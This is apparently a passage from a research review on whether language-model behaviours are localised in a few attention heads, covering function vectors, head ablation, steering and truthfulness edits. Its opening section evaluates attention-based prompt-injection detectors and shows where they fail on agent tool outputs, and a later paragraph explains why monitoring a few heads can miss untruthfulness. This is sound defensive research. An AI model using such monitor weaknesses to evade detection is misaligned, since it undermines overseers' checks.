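Here *M<sub>I</sub>* is the attention mass from the last token to the user's task, and *M<sub>D</sub>* is the mass on the outside data. To choose heads, Attention Tracker compares each head's focus scores on harmless and attacked examples. It keeps a head if the harmless average minus four standard deviations is above the attacked average plus four standard deviations. A head with averages of 0.60 and 0.40 qualifies if both standard deviations are 0.02 (0.52 against 0.48), but not if they are 0.03 (0.48 against 0.52). The detector then averages the selected heads' scores and raises an alarm if the result falls below a threshold.

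Hung and colleagues reported that heads selected once on synthetic examples work on other data. Kawasaki and Lee tested this on four datasets and built an alternative, AttnDA, which gives every head a positive or negative weight. The table shows AUROC averaged over five models.

| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic examples | Attention Tracker, examples from the same dataset | AttnDA, examples from the same dataset |
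|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step agents) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing, even when it selected heads using examples from that dataset. Its selection rule seems to be part of the problem, because it keeps only heads that give a smaller share of their attention to the user's task during an attack. In Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7 per cent of heads gave a larger share during attacks on AgentDojo, so the rule excludes them. AttnDA can use these heads, and they carried 27.1 per cent of its total squared weight on AgentDojo, compared with at most 3.6 per cent on any other dataset.

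Kawasaki and Lee also used cosine similarity (1 means the same pattern of weights, 0 means no relation) to compare the weights that AttnDA gave to heads on different datasets. AgentDojo's weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from the other datasets. Repeated samples from AgentDojo had a similarity of 0.80, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Knowing which heads signal an attack in a short prompt is therefore little help in predicting which heads will signal one in an agent's long record of tool outputs.

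The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples, and Kawasaki and Lee compared head weights in one small model. When they resampled the data, the weights of about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign, so Kawasaki and Lee don't interpret individual heads. AttnDA did not solve the transfer problem either, scoring 0.62 on AgentDojo when trained on synthetic examples and 0.94 when trained on examples from AgentDojo itself. To protect an agent this way, developers would need attack examples from the kind of work the agent does.

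## How far does the concentration hold across tasks, models and training stages?

The heads that matter can differ between kinds of prompt, and their number may vary too. Most studies so far covered only a few models each, and tests on a wider range of models give mixed results. Function vectors often need far more than 20 heads, and in some models they hardly work, yet removing five heads can severely impair a model's arithmetic.

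### Function vectors in 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. They built vectors from 2 to 1,024 heads, tried adding them at every layer, and scaled them by factors from 0.5 to 64.

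For comparison, they tested task vectors, which involve no choice of heads. A task vector replaces the model's whole residual stream at one layer with the residual stream from a prompt that contains examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations that reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieves with five examples in its prompt.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
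|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The second row overstates how well function vectors work, because it reports the best of about 2,000 settings in a 32-layer model, on only 50 test words per task. Even with the best setting, about a quarter of the combinations did not reach half the accuracy reached with examples. Task vectors did better than function vectors with default settings, so selecting heads is not always an advantage.

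The number of heads needed depended on the task. On average across models, antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation into English worked best with few heads. Translation out of English worked less well with 2, 16 or 32 heads and improved with 64 or 128. Individual models could differ. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had little effect until it contained 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Todd and colleagues had used 10 heads for the same task in GPT-J.

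Da Silva and colleagues take the Mistral result as some evidence against localisation for that model and task. The result doesn't show that Mistral normally uses 512 heads to name a capital, because a ranking that placed the important heads too low would produce the same curve. A vector might also work better just because it is longer, but the search over strengths makes this less likely. The researchers looked for a cause in the models' designs, including the numbers of layers, heads and shared keys and values, and found no pattern.

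Post-trained models did better than base models on average, especially with many heads in the vector. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may spread access to information over more heads. This is only a hypothesis, because results varied widely and task vectors worked worse after post-training. Davidson and colleagues followed instruction vectors through the stages of post-training, but they could not test the hypothesis because they always used 20 heads.

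### An instruction stored at its last token

Function vectors usually come from the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the task and the input. *Patches of Nonlinearity* examined the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. The input comes after that token, so whatever the model has stored there cannot depend on the input.

The researchers used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, in base, fine-tuned and preference-optimised versions. The instructions included saying whether an animal can fly and naming its typical colour. The researchers ran each model on the full prompt and saved the residual stream at the end of the instruction. Then they ran the model on a filler token followed by the animal's name, and replaced the filler's state at one or two layers with the saved one. If this helps the model answer, the saved state must contain information about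 the instruction. They measured the change in the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

In the base model with 1 billion parameters, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the score on the flying task by 0.17. No single layer was among the ten best combinations, so neither layer alone can have raised it by more than about 0.05. The researchers call this superadditivity: the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

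Superadditivity was weaker or absent in other cases. On antonyms, patching layer 3 alone raised the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model's score by 0.14, and no pair of layers did better. In the preference-optimised 7-billion-parameter model, patching layer 8 alone gave 0.11 on comparatives ("tall" to "taller"), and the best pairs gave 0.12.

The researchers also tested, prompt by prompt, whether a pair of layers did at least as well as the two layers' separate effects added together, and they report significant results for all models and tasks. The test seems to contain an error. Its statistics match what you would get by comparing a share between 0 and 1 with 50 instead of 0.5, which would look significant whatever the data. The statistic for layers 4 and 8 implies that the pair matched or beat the sum on 57 of 100 prompts, and the figures for the next three pairs on that task are 72, 88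 and 91. The averages are better evidence than the test, and they support joint effects on only some tasks.

The researchers studied how the 1-billion-parameter models use the stored instruction by tracing paths of strong attention from the instruction's last token to the answer. They compared an instruction to give an adjective's antonym with one to give its comparative. The two instructions activated nearly the same heads in the first layers but different heads in later ones. The researchers conclude that the stored instruction selects which later pathways are active.

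If so, the heads that matter would depend on the instruction, much as some heads changed roles depending on how the prompt conflicted with memory. But the tracing involved no intervention, and two instructions that require different answers would probably produce different activity in late layers anyway. A stronger test would swap the stored instructions and check whether the later heads switch too.

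### How joint effects distort single-head scores

Suppose that heads A and B both feed a neuron in a later feed-forward block, and that the neuron's output is

$$n = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

where *a* and *b* are the contributions of the two heads. On the intact prompt both contribute 1, so the neuron outputs 1, and this adds 2 to the log-probability of the right answer. On the corrupted prompt both contribute 0. A third head, C, adds 0.3 to the log-probability by itself.

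| Heads changed | Gain from patching the corrupted prompt | Loss from ablation on the intact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Patching one head at a time ranks C first and gives A and B a score of zero. A function vector built from the top head would leave out the two heads that matter most. Ablation identifies both, but their scores add up to 4, while their real joint effect is 2.

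This shows how superadditivity could affect head rankings, but *Patches of Nonlinearity* patched the whole residual stream at each layer, so it doesn't show how often single heads interact this way.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating heads one at a time made little difference on most samples. The researchers therefore ablated many at once, usually 75 per cent of them, and scored the heads from the results. Rankings based on ablating more than half the heads at a time accounted for the model's behaviour with fewer heads than rankings based on ablating smaller sets.

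### Removing five heads

The strongest recent evidence for concentration comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Compressed sensing is a way of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. Here the numbers are the effects of removing each head. The researchers removed a different set of heads in each of *M* runs, recorded the model's accuracy, and solved

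$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here *y* lists the accuracies, *β*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy with no heads removed, *Φ* records which heads were removed in each run, and *x* gives the estimated effect of removing each head. The last term penalises large values, so most heads get an effect of zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, 100 runs with about 20 heads removed in each were enough, whereas testing every head separately would take 1,024 runs.

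The table shows the effect of removing the top-ranked heads from this model. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems, and the last column is the average change on four tests of language understanding and knowledge.

| Heads removed | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Change on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | – |
| 1 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 47.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 44.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 38.9 | −0.5 |
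| 5 | 30.1 | −1.1 |

This drop of 48.4 points was larger than the average of 40.6 points that Bair and colleagues found when they repeated the search with different random seeds. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6 points. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages, instead of zero, still lowered performance by 36.3 points, so the result doesn't depend on zero ablation.

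Removing just two heads caused most of the damage. Earlier work on arithmetic in the same model found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. If these heads copy the numbers for later layers to add, the model can't do arithmetic without them, even though they don't do the calculation. Bair and colleagues describe their heads as necessary but not sufficient, because models did poorly with the selected heads intact and most of the others removed. Removing a few necessary heads can therefore break a task, even though a function vector needs over a hundred heads to trigger one.

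The losses on other tests are small partly because Bair and colleagues excluded from their selection "universal heads", which affect many tasks at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single universal head in the second layer cut accuracy from 78.5 to 1.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 68.0 to 23.2 per cent on MMLU. The four tests in the average are also all multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so they would not reveal damage to longer written answers.

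The method would also miss most backup heads. Each run removes about 20 of the 1,024 heads, so the chance that any of the 100 runs removes both a given head and its backup is about 4 per cent.

Other abilities were less concentrated. Removing the top five heads for programming lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 11.7 points on MBPP, a set of short coding problems. On questions about hazardous biology, removing the top five heads lowered accuracy only from 72.5 to 72.0 per cent.

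### Is the concentration stronger in larger models?

Bair and colleagues write that larger models tend to be more localised. Their results for the Qwen2.5 models do not support this. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 31.7 points in the model with 3 billion parameters, 60.5 in the one with 7 billion and 23.3 in the one with 14 billion. The two larger Llama models did lose more points than the smallest, but the smallest had less accuracy to lose. The next table gives the loss as a share of the original accuracy.

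| Model | Heads | GSM8K: before | Points lost | Share lost | MBPP: before | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% | 32.2 | 6.9 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% | 46.2 | 10.4 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% | 58.4 | 11.7 | 20% |

By this measure, arithmetic depends less on five heads in the larger models, and programming depends on them about equally in all three. Five heads are also a larger fraction of the heads in a small model, so the comparison doesn't establish how concentration changes with size.

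Small models can also depend on one head for a test format. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy on MMLU and the hazardous-knowledge questions nearly to chance but had little effect on three other tests. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head handles multiple-choice questions about knowledge, and they found no equivalent in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Is there a similar result for instruction following?

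Bair and colleagues did not target instruction following itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison in *Instruction Anchor*, a study of models that take both images and text. They gave models an image and a passage that supported different answers, followed by an instruction to use one of them. They scored each head by how much its output at the instruction's tokens favoured the answer from the specified source.

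In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, setting the outputs of the top 40 heads (about 5 per cent) to zero at those tokens reduced obedience to instructions to use the text by about 60 percentage points in cases where the model had originally obeyed. Zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. In cases where the model had disobeyed, amplifying the top 30 heads made it obey about 60 per cent of the time.

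These heads seem to be specific to one kind of instruction. Zeroing 30 of them lowered the model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, only from 66.4 to 65.3. The top heads for using the text were also largely different from those for using the image, and zeroing only the heads that were in both groups had a negligible effect.

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) is a wider comparison, covering nine tasks in three instruction-tuned models, and it makes a general set of heads less likely. What the researchers learned on one task transferred poorly to others, except between tasks that required similar skills. Their ablations showed sparse dependencies between tasks, often in one direction only, rather than a common representation. They also found that models keep checking constraints while writing, so a score based on the first token of an answer could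 miss much of the process.

### Is the head the right unit?

Attention heads move information between positions, and feed-forward blocks then transform it. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to instructions. They used 1,200 instructions in six categories, such as code, mathematics and summarisation, and kept the neurons that were active on the largest share of each instruction's tokens. Instructions in the same category shared more of these neurons than instructions in different categories did. The neurons' distribution across layers was similar before and after fine-tuning.

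One of their models, Qwen1.5-MoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Here too, instructions of the same category activated similar experts. But instructions about mathematics also share vocabulary, so the neurons and experts may be responding to the words. Their activity alone doesn't show that the model needs them to follow the instruction.

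Groups of heads are another option. Some of the heads that Bair and colleagues selected shared keys and values with each other, which suggests that several heads may be using the same stored content. Larger groups, however, can be too broad to localise anything. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides models into communities of heads, and the one linked to induction in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. In 17 layers it includes more than half of the heads, which leaves too few for a separate matched control. The closest control shared 222 heads with the community, and removing that control eliminated 90.5 per cent of the effect under study.

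Heads are convenient to experiment on, but explaining how an instruction leads to an answer would probably require tracing a path through several heads and feed-forward blocks. For example, knowing that the arithmetic heads attend to the two numbers doesn't explain how the model adds them.

### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, especially Llama and Qwen.

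| Source | Models | Parameters | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues | 36 models in 14 families | 1.5–70 billion | Adding function vectors |
| Bair and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | 1–14 billion | Removing heads |
| *Patches of Nonlinearity* | OLMo 2 | 1 and 7 billion | Patching layers |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL (main head tests) | 7 billion | Zeroing and amplifying heads |

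Recent work still uses small models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) compares removing induction heads with removing function-vector heads in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. The SpotLight tests included larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but SpotLight steers every head, so the tests provide little evidence about concentration. These experiments require access to a model's internal values, so outside researchers can't run them on closed commercial models.

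Evidence on mixture-of-experts models is more limited. Besides the neuron study, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that information from images and text also collects at the instruction's tokens in a mixture-of-experts model and in a larger dense one. Their finding describes the information's route but doesn't show that a few heads carry it.

*ATTNPO* (2026) studies reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. It looks for heads that focus on the essential steps and ignore redundant ones while the model writes its final answer. It scores heads by their attention weights rather than by removing them. In other models, writing out the reasoning first made retrieval heads more important, but in Gemma-4-26B it made three otherwise important heads unnecessary.

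## Does a successful edit show that a behaviour is located in the edited heads?

In many of the studies so far, researchers score the heads, edit those with the highest scores, and treat the change in behaviour as evidence that the behaviour is located in those heads. Wang and Veitch tested this inference on a method that makes a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 heads. With the original edit, the 16 heads did far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each location, random heads often did just as well.

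### Shifting the heads that best detect truth

Li, Patel and colleagues introduced the method, inference-time intervention, in 2023. It relies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of a misconception. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. The experimenter trains a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The method then edits the heads with the most accurate probes by adding a fixed vector to their outputs at every token the model writes:

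$$a_h^{\text{new}} = a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,u_h$$

Here *u<sub>h</sub>* is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, scaled to length 1. The standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction is *σ<sub>h</sub>*, and *α* sets the strength. Suppose a head averages (1, 1) on false answers and (3, 1) on true ones. The direction is then (1, 0). With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a strength of 6, the method adds (3, 0) to the head's output.

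Li, Patel and colleagues found that shifting 16 of a model's 1,024 heads made its answers more truthful and kept them informative. Shifting all the heads did not make the answers any more truthful. Both results seem to suggest that the model's truthfulness is located in those 16 heads.

The edit itself is weak evidence about what the heads do. Adding a fixed vector to a head's output is equivalent to multiplying that vector by the output matrix and adding the result to the residual stream. The head still attends to the same positions and moves the same content. An experimenter could add that second vector directly to the stream and get the same effect, so the head matters only as the source of the vector.

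### Random heads with the original edit

Wang and Veitch began by strengthening the case for the 16 heads. They used Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. They drew 16 heads at random, computed vectors for them in the usual way and tried a range of strengths, then repeated this with other random sets until they had 16 results. Two judge models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score was the product of the two averages. (Truthfulness alone would reward a model that declined every question.)

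The selected heads scored much higher than the random sets, with a *p*-value of 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Taken alone, these results suggest that the selected heads are special.

But the method uses the same data to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the head's outputs differ little between true and false answers, so a vector computed from the difference between their averages is mostly noise. Random heads might have failed because their vectors were bad, and might have worked with better ones.

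### Training the best edit for each location

To remove this problem, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each location allows. They paired true and false answers to the same question, which gave 6,560 training pairs, and trained the edit with an objective called IPO, which developers also use for preference optimisation:

$$\min \sum_i \left[\log\frac{p(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}{p(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{p_0(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}{p_0(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

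For question *x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>* is the true answer and *y<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>* the false one. The edited model's probabilities are *p*, and the original model's are *p*<sub>0</sub>. Training raises the log odds of the true answer over the false one towards a target increase of 1/(2*τ*). If the true answer goes from half as probable as the false one to three times as probable as it, the odds grow by a factor of 6 and the log odds increase by 1.79. When *τ* is 0.25, the target is 2, so this pair is just below the target. Training also penalises overshooting, which discourages larger changes than necessary.

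The edit has two trained parts:

$$r^{\text{new}} = r + (g \cdot o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h\, b_h$$

Here *r* is the residual stream after the layer, *o* is a list of the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and *W<sub>h</sub>* is a head's output matrix. For each head in the chosen set *H*, the trained vector *b<sub>h</sub>* determines what the edit writes. The trained vector *g* determines how strongly, depending on the heads' outputs at that token. The edit is a small LoRA update to the output matrix, rearranged so that an experimenter can confine it to particular heads. Inference-time intervention is a simpler version with constant strength.

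To set an upper limit, they trained the edit on every head in every layer. They call this fine-tuning the entire model, although it changes only the attention output matrices, each by a single pair of vectors. It gave an almost perfect combination of truthful and informative answers, far better than inference-time intervention. The earlier finding that shifting all the heads doesn't help therefore holds for the original edit but not for better ones. Zhang and colleagues' finding that PASTA works worse on all heads than on selected ones also comes from a single kind of edit, so it may not hold for others.

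### Sixteen random heads, then one

With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as all the heads together. But 16 random heads often did as well too, even though the same random sets had failed with the original edit. The selected heads' success is therefore not strong evidence that the behaviour is located in them.

Sixteen heads might give training too much freedom to test whether location matters, so Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit for each. Five of these edits worked as well as editing all the heads, and none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy. If the 24 heads are typical, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 430. The other 19 edits worked less well, so location still made some difference.

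A rough calculation suggests how a random head can do this. Each head in this model can write in only 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Suppose later layers respond to truthfulness along one direction, and a head's 128 dimensions are oriented at random. The closest vector the head can write has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with that direction, the square root of 128/4,096. To push the model as hard as a direct edit would, the head has to write a vector 5.7 times as long, most of which points in other directions. Training can search for a vector whose components in those other directions do little harm.

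The single-head result is less extreme than it sounds, because the edit changes only one head's output but can set its strength using the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. Wang and Veitch restricted *b<sub>h</sub>* to the chosen head but deliberately left *g* free, to get close to the best possible edit. The edit therefore has 4,096 + 128 trained numbers, compared with a 128-number vector in inference-time intervention. If other heads in the layer carry information about truth, an edit to a random head can use it. A version that could read only from the chosen head would show how much a single head can do without information from the others.

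Even with trained edits, the selected heads kept one small advantage over random heads in multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write something else. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

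### What this means for localisation

The 16 selected heads control truthfulness in the weakest sense, which is that changing them changes the behaviour. Many other heads also meet that standard, so the claim is uninformative. Wang and Veitch contrast it with a strict standard, under which the location has to be unique or at least necessary. Someone who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would need the strict standard, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without showing up in those heads.

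They also write that truthfulness does not appear to be localisable, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A model could rely entirely on head A to tell true answers from false ones, and training an edit to head B could still make its answers truthful, as long as later layers respond to B's output. The results would look just like those from Alpaca, even though the behaviour was localised in A. Successful edits to random heads show that an edit can't identify the heads a model normally uses, but they don't show that there are no such heads.

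The trained edits don't test sufficiency in the usual sense. The usual test replaces a head's output with one the head produced on another prompt, whereas training can find outputs the head would never produce. Testing whether the 16 heads are necessary would require removing them, which Wang and Veitch did not do.

Their main point doesn't depend on these details, because even a single case where strong editing evidence fails to pick out a location shows that such evidence isn't enough by itself. But the case comes from one 2023 model and one set of questions, so we can't tell from it how often such evidence misleads.

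### The same mismatch for stored facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, an earlier study, found a related problem in feed-forward layers, where many researchers look for stored facts. It compared two measurements on 652 factual prompts that GPT-J completes correctly. The first, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that estimates where a fact is stored. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the original model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures the fraction of the lost probability that this recovers. If the probability rises to 0.47, for instance, those layers score about 0.51.

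The second measurement was how well ROME, an editing method that changes the feed-forward weights in one layer, could make the model state a false answer. The score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in layers with high tracing scores.

In layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

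Part of the reason is probably that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation to explain. Most of the differences between layers must come from the failure in the last one. As with the random heads in Alpaca, a successful edit gives little information about where the fact was, because the method can rewrite a fact in almost any layer. The researchers also found the same weak relationship with other editing methods, models and datasets.

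They then made the editing task more like tracing by requiring the edit to bring back the right answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing scores now predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by its tracing score. How useful a location looks therefore depends partly on whether the test and the edit have the same goal.

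### Detecting an error without being able to fix it

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for heads that could make a model reason correctly. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines six numbers to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 solves the puzzle, while multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end. The model writes out each step and can go back to an earlier state.

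Probes could predict from the model's internal values whether it would reach a correct answer, with an AUROC that was above chance early in the solution and reached about 0.94 by the end. Steering with the same information did not help. Nwadike and colleagues compared steering the heads with the largest separation between correct and incorrect solutions with steering random heads, using 512 test puzzles per setting. The selected heads had no consistent advantage, whether the researchers steered a few heads or many.

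Comparing selected heads with random ones provides little evidence against head selection, because none of the edits worked reliably on any set of heads. In one of the best results, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 others wrong. Even vectors trained directly to raise the probability of the right answer corrected 5 and made 3 wrong.

The trained vectors succeeded in Alpaca but failed in ChainSearch, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model can often become more truthful by favouring answers to which it already assigns a high probability. In ChainSearch the right move depends on the six numbers and the target, so adding the same vector every time can't produce the right move for each problem. The result is better evidence that a head can carry a signal of success even when editing that head gives no control over success, in even the weakest sense.

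### Existing routes and new ones

One reasonable defence of the simple edits is that a difference between a head's average outputs contains only what the head already does differently in the two conditions. If applying that difference changes the model's behaviour, later layers must already respond to that kind of output. Training, by contrast, can build a route that the unedited model never uses. On this view, random heads did badly with the original edit because they don't normally carry much information about truth, and they did well after training because training gave them a new function.

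If so, selecting heads should help simple edits more than trained ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they steered three models towards refusing, criticising a user's work honestly or writing in verse. Their trained edit, ReFT, learns which parts of a head's output to change and what to change them to. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for showing the behaviour, staying relevant and being fluent. The table gives success rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and task and, within each combination, over 120 settings of edit strength and number of heads.

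| Edit | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference between average outputs | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Overwriting with the average output | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Trained edit | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Choosing heads by patching beats choosing them at random by 0.20 with the first edit and by 0.08 with the trained one. In the researchers' own tests, at least one of their selection methods significantly beat the alternatives in 94 per cent of comparisons with the first edit, 78 per cent with the second and 44 per cent with the trained one. These averages include settings that edit half or all of the heads, where the choice of heads makes little or no difference, so the advantage is probably larger when few heads are edited.

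The trained edits are a poor test of what an optimal edit can do, however, because on average they worked worse than the simple ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had 50 pairs of prompts per task, compared with 6,560 pairs of answers in the truthfulness study. The smaller gap also came mostly from Qwen-14B, where trained edits succeeded 35% of the time on heads chosen by patching and 13% on random heads. In the other two models, the choice of heads made almost no difference (37% in both cases for OLMo-13B, 23% against 21% for SOLAR-10.7B).

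Selecting particular heads wasn't always necessary for simple edits either. For honest criticism, steering a random 3 per cent of the heads could succeed every time on the original prompts, and in some models and tasks steering all the heads worked as well as steering a few. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect selection to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several behaviours at once, but they haven't tested this. On new prompts, success rates ranged from 10 to 30 per cent for honest criticism and from 40 to 80 per cent for refusals.

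Another kind of edit gives a cleaner test of existing routes. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* strengthens whatever the head is already signalling:

$$a_h^{\text{new}} = a_h + \alpha\,\big((a_h - \mu_h)\cdot v_h\big)\,v_h$$

Here *μ<sub>h</sub>* is the head's average output, and *v<sub>h</sub>* is a direction of length 1 that separates opposite answers, such as "left" and "right". With the strength set to 2.75, the edit multiplies the head's deviation from its average along that direction by 3.75. If the head's output for a particular image is slightly towards "left", the edit moves it much further towards "left". If the output is close to average along that direction, it hardly changes. The edit can only help if the head already carries useful information about the image, because it doesn't supply an answer itself.

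The researchers chose the heads by activation patching and steered one head in Gemma3-4B, seven in Ministral3-3B and 12 in InternVL3.5-4B. Average accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose by 7.9, 6.5 and 1.4 points respectively. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. This is some of the best evidence that selected heads take part in the behaviour, but it doesn't show that they produce it on their own. The evidence would be even stronger if the random heads came from the same layers and their outputs also separated the two answers.

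### Steering with less damage

Even if editing many different heads can produce the same change, some of those edits may have fewer side effects. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones. They compared a model's average internal states with and without each persona, and traced how the difference changed from layer to layer. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the direction of this difference shifted sharply after one attention layer and then stayed much the same. Three heads in that layer, which the researchers call Style Modulation Heads, contributed most to the difference for every persona.

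They compared steering these heads with steering at coarser sites, such as the whole attention layer or the residual stream. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the persona and for how coherent it was. They then averaged the persona scores each site could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. When they steered Qwen to be humorous, the three heads scored 60.7, the whole attention output 28.9, and the residual stream 17.8 or 29.6, depending on where in the layer they steered. They tested both strengthening and suppressing each of six personas, and the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were cases of strengthening harmful traits.

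This supports selection as a practical method, since editing the three heads produces more of the persona for the same loss of coherence. It is weaker evidence of location, because the main comparison is with larger parts of the model, not with other groups of three heads. Izawa and colleagues did steer the layer's heads one at a time, and those with higher contribution scores tended to strengthen the persona more. But the score comes from the same average difference that the edit adds, so a head with a large difference gets both a high score and, at a fixed strength, a larger change. Trying every head at its own best strength would show whether high-scoring heads have more control over the persona or were only changed more.

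There is more direct evidence here that the heads are necessary, because zeroing the high-scoring heads sharply weakened the persona and zeroing random heads did not. Izawa and colleagues also found such heads in Gemma 3 12B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but there the heads were spread over several layers.

The truthfulness results are also consistent with edits at selected and random heads having different side effects. Wang and Veitch measured whether answers were truthful and informative, but an edit could damage many other abilities. If an edit at a random head needs a long vector to push the model in the right direction, it might disturb arithmetic or translation without lowering either score. Nobody has yet compared the trained edits at selected and random heads on a broad set of other tasks, so it isn't clear whether editing the selected heads would do less harm.

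### From truth and style to instructions

None of these behaviours is instruction following in general. Truthfulness doesn't require an instruction. An instruction may ask for a persona or for verse, but it can also ask for many other things. In Qwen, zeroing the three style heads did not lower performance on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, so these heads seem to carry out some instructions about style but not to be needed for those about length or format.

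Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested inference-time intervention on instructions of the second kind. They gave the model an ordinary question with no instruction and tried to make its answer meet a requirement through steering alone. The five requirements were to write in lowercase, answer in one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". The answer also had to be coherent and address the question.

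The heads were chosen by training probes to distinguish questions with the instruction attached from questions without it. This task was far too easy. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads had probes that classified all 40 validation examples correctly, and the percentage of successful answers to 200 test questions.

| Requirement | Heads with perfect probes | No steering | Instruction in the prompt | Vector added to the residual stream | 48 selected heads steered |
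|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 745 | 0 | 97.5 | 85 | 0 |
| One sentence | 682 | 0 | 94 | 67 | 0.5 |
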